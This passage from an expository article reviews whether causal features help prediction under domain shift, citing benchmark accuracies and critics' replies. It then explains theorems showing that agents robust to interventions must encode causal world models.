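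Reddy and colleagues used the same three sets of features in *When Shifts Happen — Confounding is to Blame*, a 2026 conference presentation. Their accuracies in new domains show the size of the differences:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
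| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

The strict causal sets were small, with only 5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models restricted to these sets mostly predicted the most common answer for everyone, so much of their disadvantage may come from having too little information. The wider causal sets are a fairer test, and models using them nearly match those using the full sets without clearly beating them.

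Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassifying a few features could explain the result. They moved single features in and out of the sets and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only notable exception was a task predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in new domains. This exception doesn't support causal predictors, because that skill surely affects whether a student answers correctly.

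### Why the causes did not win

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the tasks did not meet the theory's conditions. In the three tasks they examined, many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal were among those whose relationship with the outcome changed most. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. Many other features had a stable relationship with the outcome, so using them improved the models' predictions.

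They also ran a simulation in which the causal feature predicts better. It uses the equation y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where r stands for several non-causal features and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in the test. The equation has to be read as a conditional expectation. If it were a structural equation, r would be a cause of y, and reversing s would change the mechanism of y, which the theory rules out. The laboratory test example gives the same result without this ambiguity.

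Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that a true cause can also have an unstable relationship with the outcome if a confounder is missing from the data. In the town with the job training, regressing income on attendance gives a slope of 2, because motivated people attend more. In a second town where motivation has variance 4 instead of 1, the slope would be 2.6, even though the mechanisms are the same. A record of punctuality might improve predictions in both towns by indicating motivation, even if punctuality has no effect on income. Reddy and colleagues prove that when a hidden confounder shifts like this, the best predictions require relationships specific to each environment.

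Other critics blame the benchmarks. Models that are more accurate in their training domain are usually more accurate in new domains too, which suggests that misleading correlations are rare. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this pattern arises because the test data leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to contain. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, attribute it to averaging over different kinds of cases. They found groups within standard test sets, sometimes making up more than half of the cases, on which models that were more accurate in the training domain were less accurate. But their method searches for such groups, so finding them doesn't show how often a new domain will consist of such cases.

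These replies explain the result but don't refute it. Nastl and Hardt agree that the theory is sound and dispute only how often its assumptions hold. They point out that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but helped much less in California, so even a causal relationship found in one place may not hold in another. They want supporters of causal methods to produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed. Until such benchmarks exist, using all the features is the better default for data of this kind.

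The default is wrong when someone has a specific reason to expect a relationship to stop holding. Nastl and Hardt mention a possible case, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors gave them more intensive care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of this pattern would take away the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

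A small amount of data from the new domain can also help decide. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a researcher who has several candidate formulas, each based on features that may have a stable relationship with the outcome, and a few labelled cases from the new domain. For linear formulas, they prove that this causal knowledge helps if the candidates' errors in the new domain differ by more than roughly

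log(number of candidates) / number of new cases.

If the difference is smaller, no method can reliably pick the better candidate. Leaving constant factors aside, a handful of patients would be enough to detect a gap of 6.7, like the one after the test was reversed. Detecting a gap of 0.01 would take around a hundred patients with their method, and perhaps 10,000 if the researcher chose the formula with the lower error so far. Large changes in the mechanisms produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

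*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested models that predict how several agents will move. The correct causal graph brought no direct benefit when the model had the whole scene as input, but it helped when part of the scene was hidden or the layout changed.

### Whether a robust agent must have a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether a system that copes with enough changes must already have learned what causes what. They answer with a theorem about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve high utility. Utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is, and an agent's regret is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible.

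The proof recovers probabilities from the points at which an agent changes its decision. For example, suppose a harbour master loses 3 by closing the harbour, and loses 10 by leaving it open if a storm comes and nothing otherwise. Closing is best when the chance of a storm exceeds 30%. The harbour master sees no instruments, but we announce in advance how someone will intervene on the weather.

- With probability q someone holds the air pressure low, and otherwise someone prevents any storm. As we raise q, a perfect harbour master starts closing at q = 0.5. The risk there is 30%, so P(storm | do(pressure low)) must be 0.3/0.5, or 60%.
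- With probability q someone creates a storm, and otherwise someone pushes the barometer's needle low. The harbour master now starts closing at q = 1/6, which implies that P(storm | do(needle low)) is 16%. Pushing the needle high gives the same answer, so the needle has no effect on storms.

We have learned the causal facts from decisions alone. The general theorem makes these assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, as closing a harbour does not affect the weather.
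- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If closing were always best, the decisions would reveal nothing.
- The agent does well under every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as fixing its value or adding 2 to it.
- Someone tells the agent which intervention has taken place.
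- The environment's variables include all common causes and form no loops.

If the agent's decisions are always optimal, they determine the causal diagram and the probabilities for all variables that affect the utility. The exceptions are a set of cases with Lebesgue measure zero, as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One such case is a variable that changes the spread of outcomes but not their average. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

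The theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem, because decisions under interventions contain more information than observations do. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. The theorem is consistent with Nastl and Hardt's results too, since a model can do well in one new domain without doing well under every possible intervention.

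Later work relaxes several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is about agents that aren't told about the task or the change, so anything they know about either must be in their memory of what has happened so far.

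Related work varies the agent's goals and keeps the environment fixed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent that can reach many multi-step goals must have learned how its actions change the state of the environment. An agent that only looks one step ahead need not have learned this. The paper also concludes that handling new domains requires strictly more knowledge than handling new tasks in one domain.

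*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents have low regret on average, and allows them to choose at random sometimes. The argument estimates probabilities from an agent's bets. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, and an agent must bet on whether ten attempts will produce more than k successes. A perfect agent bets on "more" for the seven values of k from 0 to 6, and against it from 7 upwards. Nayebi's formula turns this into an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10, or 65%. With 100 attempts, the estimate is 69.5%. These bets can be used to estimate the effects of the agent's actions, but generally not to answer counterfactual questions. When the agent sees only part of the state, an even bet shows only which outcome is more likely, so Nayebi has to vary the odds to recover the probabilities.

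A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections to the original theorem. One is that real agents have to discover a change through their senses, whereas the theorem's agent is told about it. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this objection and answered that coping with a change is easier for an agent that knows about it, so the harder task requires at least the same knowledge. Their answer is valid, but few real agents could meet the theorem's condition without being told about the change, so the theorem applies to few of them.

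The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from an agent's decisions, not that the agent contains a separate model and uses it to decide. An agent that used a list of the best decision for every possible intervention would satisfy the theorem equally well. The post compares this with reconstructing a utility function from someone's bets, which doesn't show that the person calculates utilities. To find out whether an agent uses a causal model, researchers would have to intervene on its internal values, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did with the Othello network.
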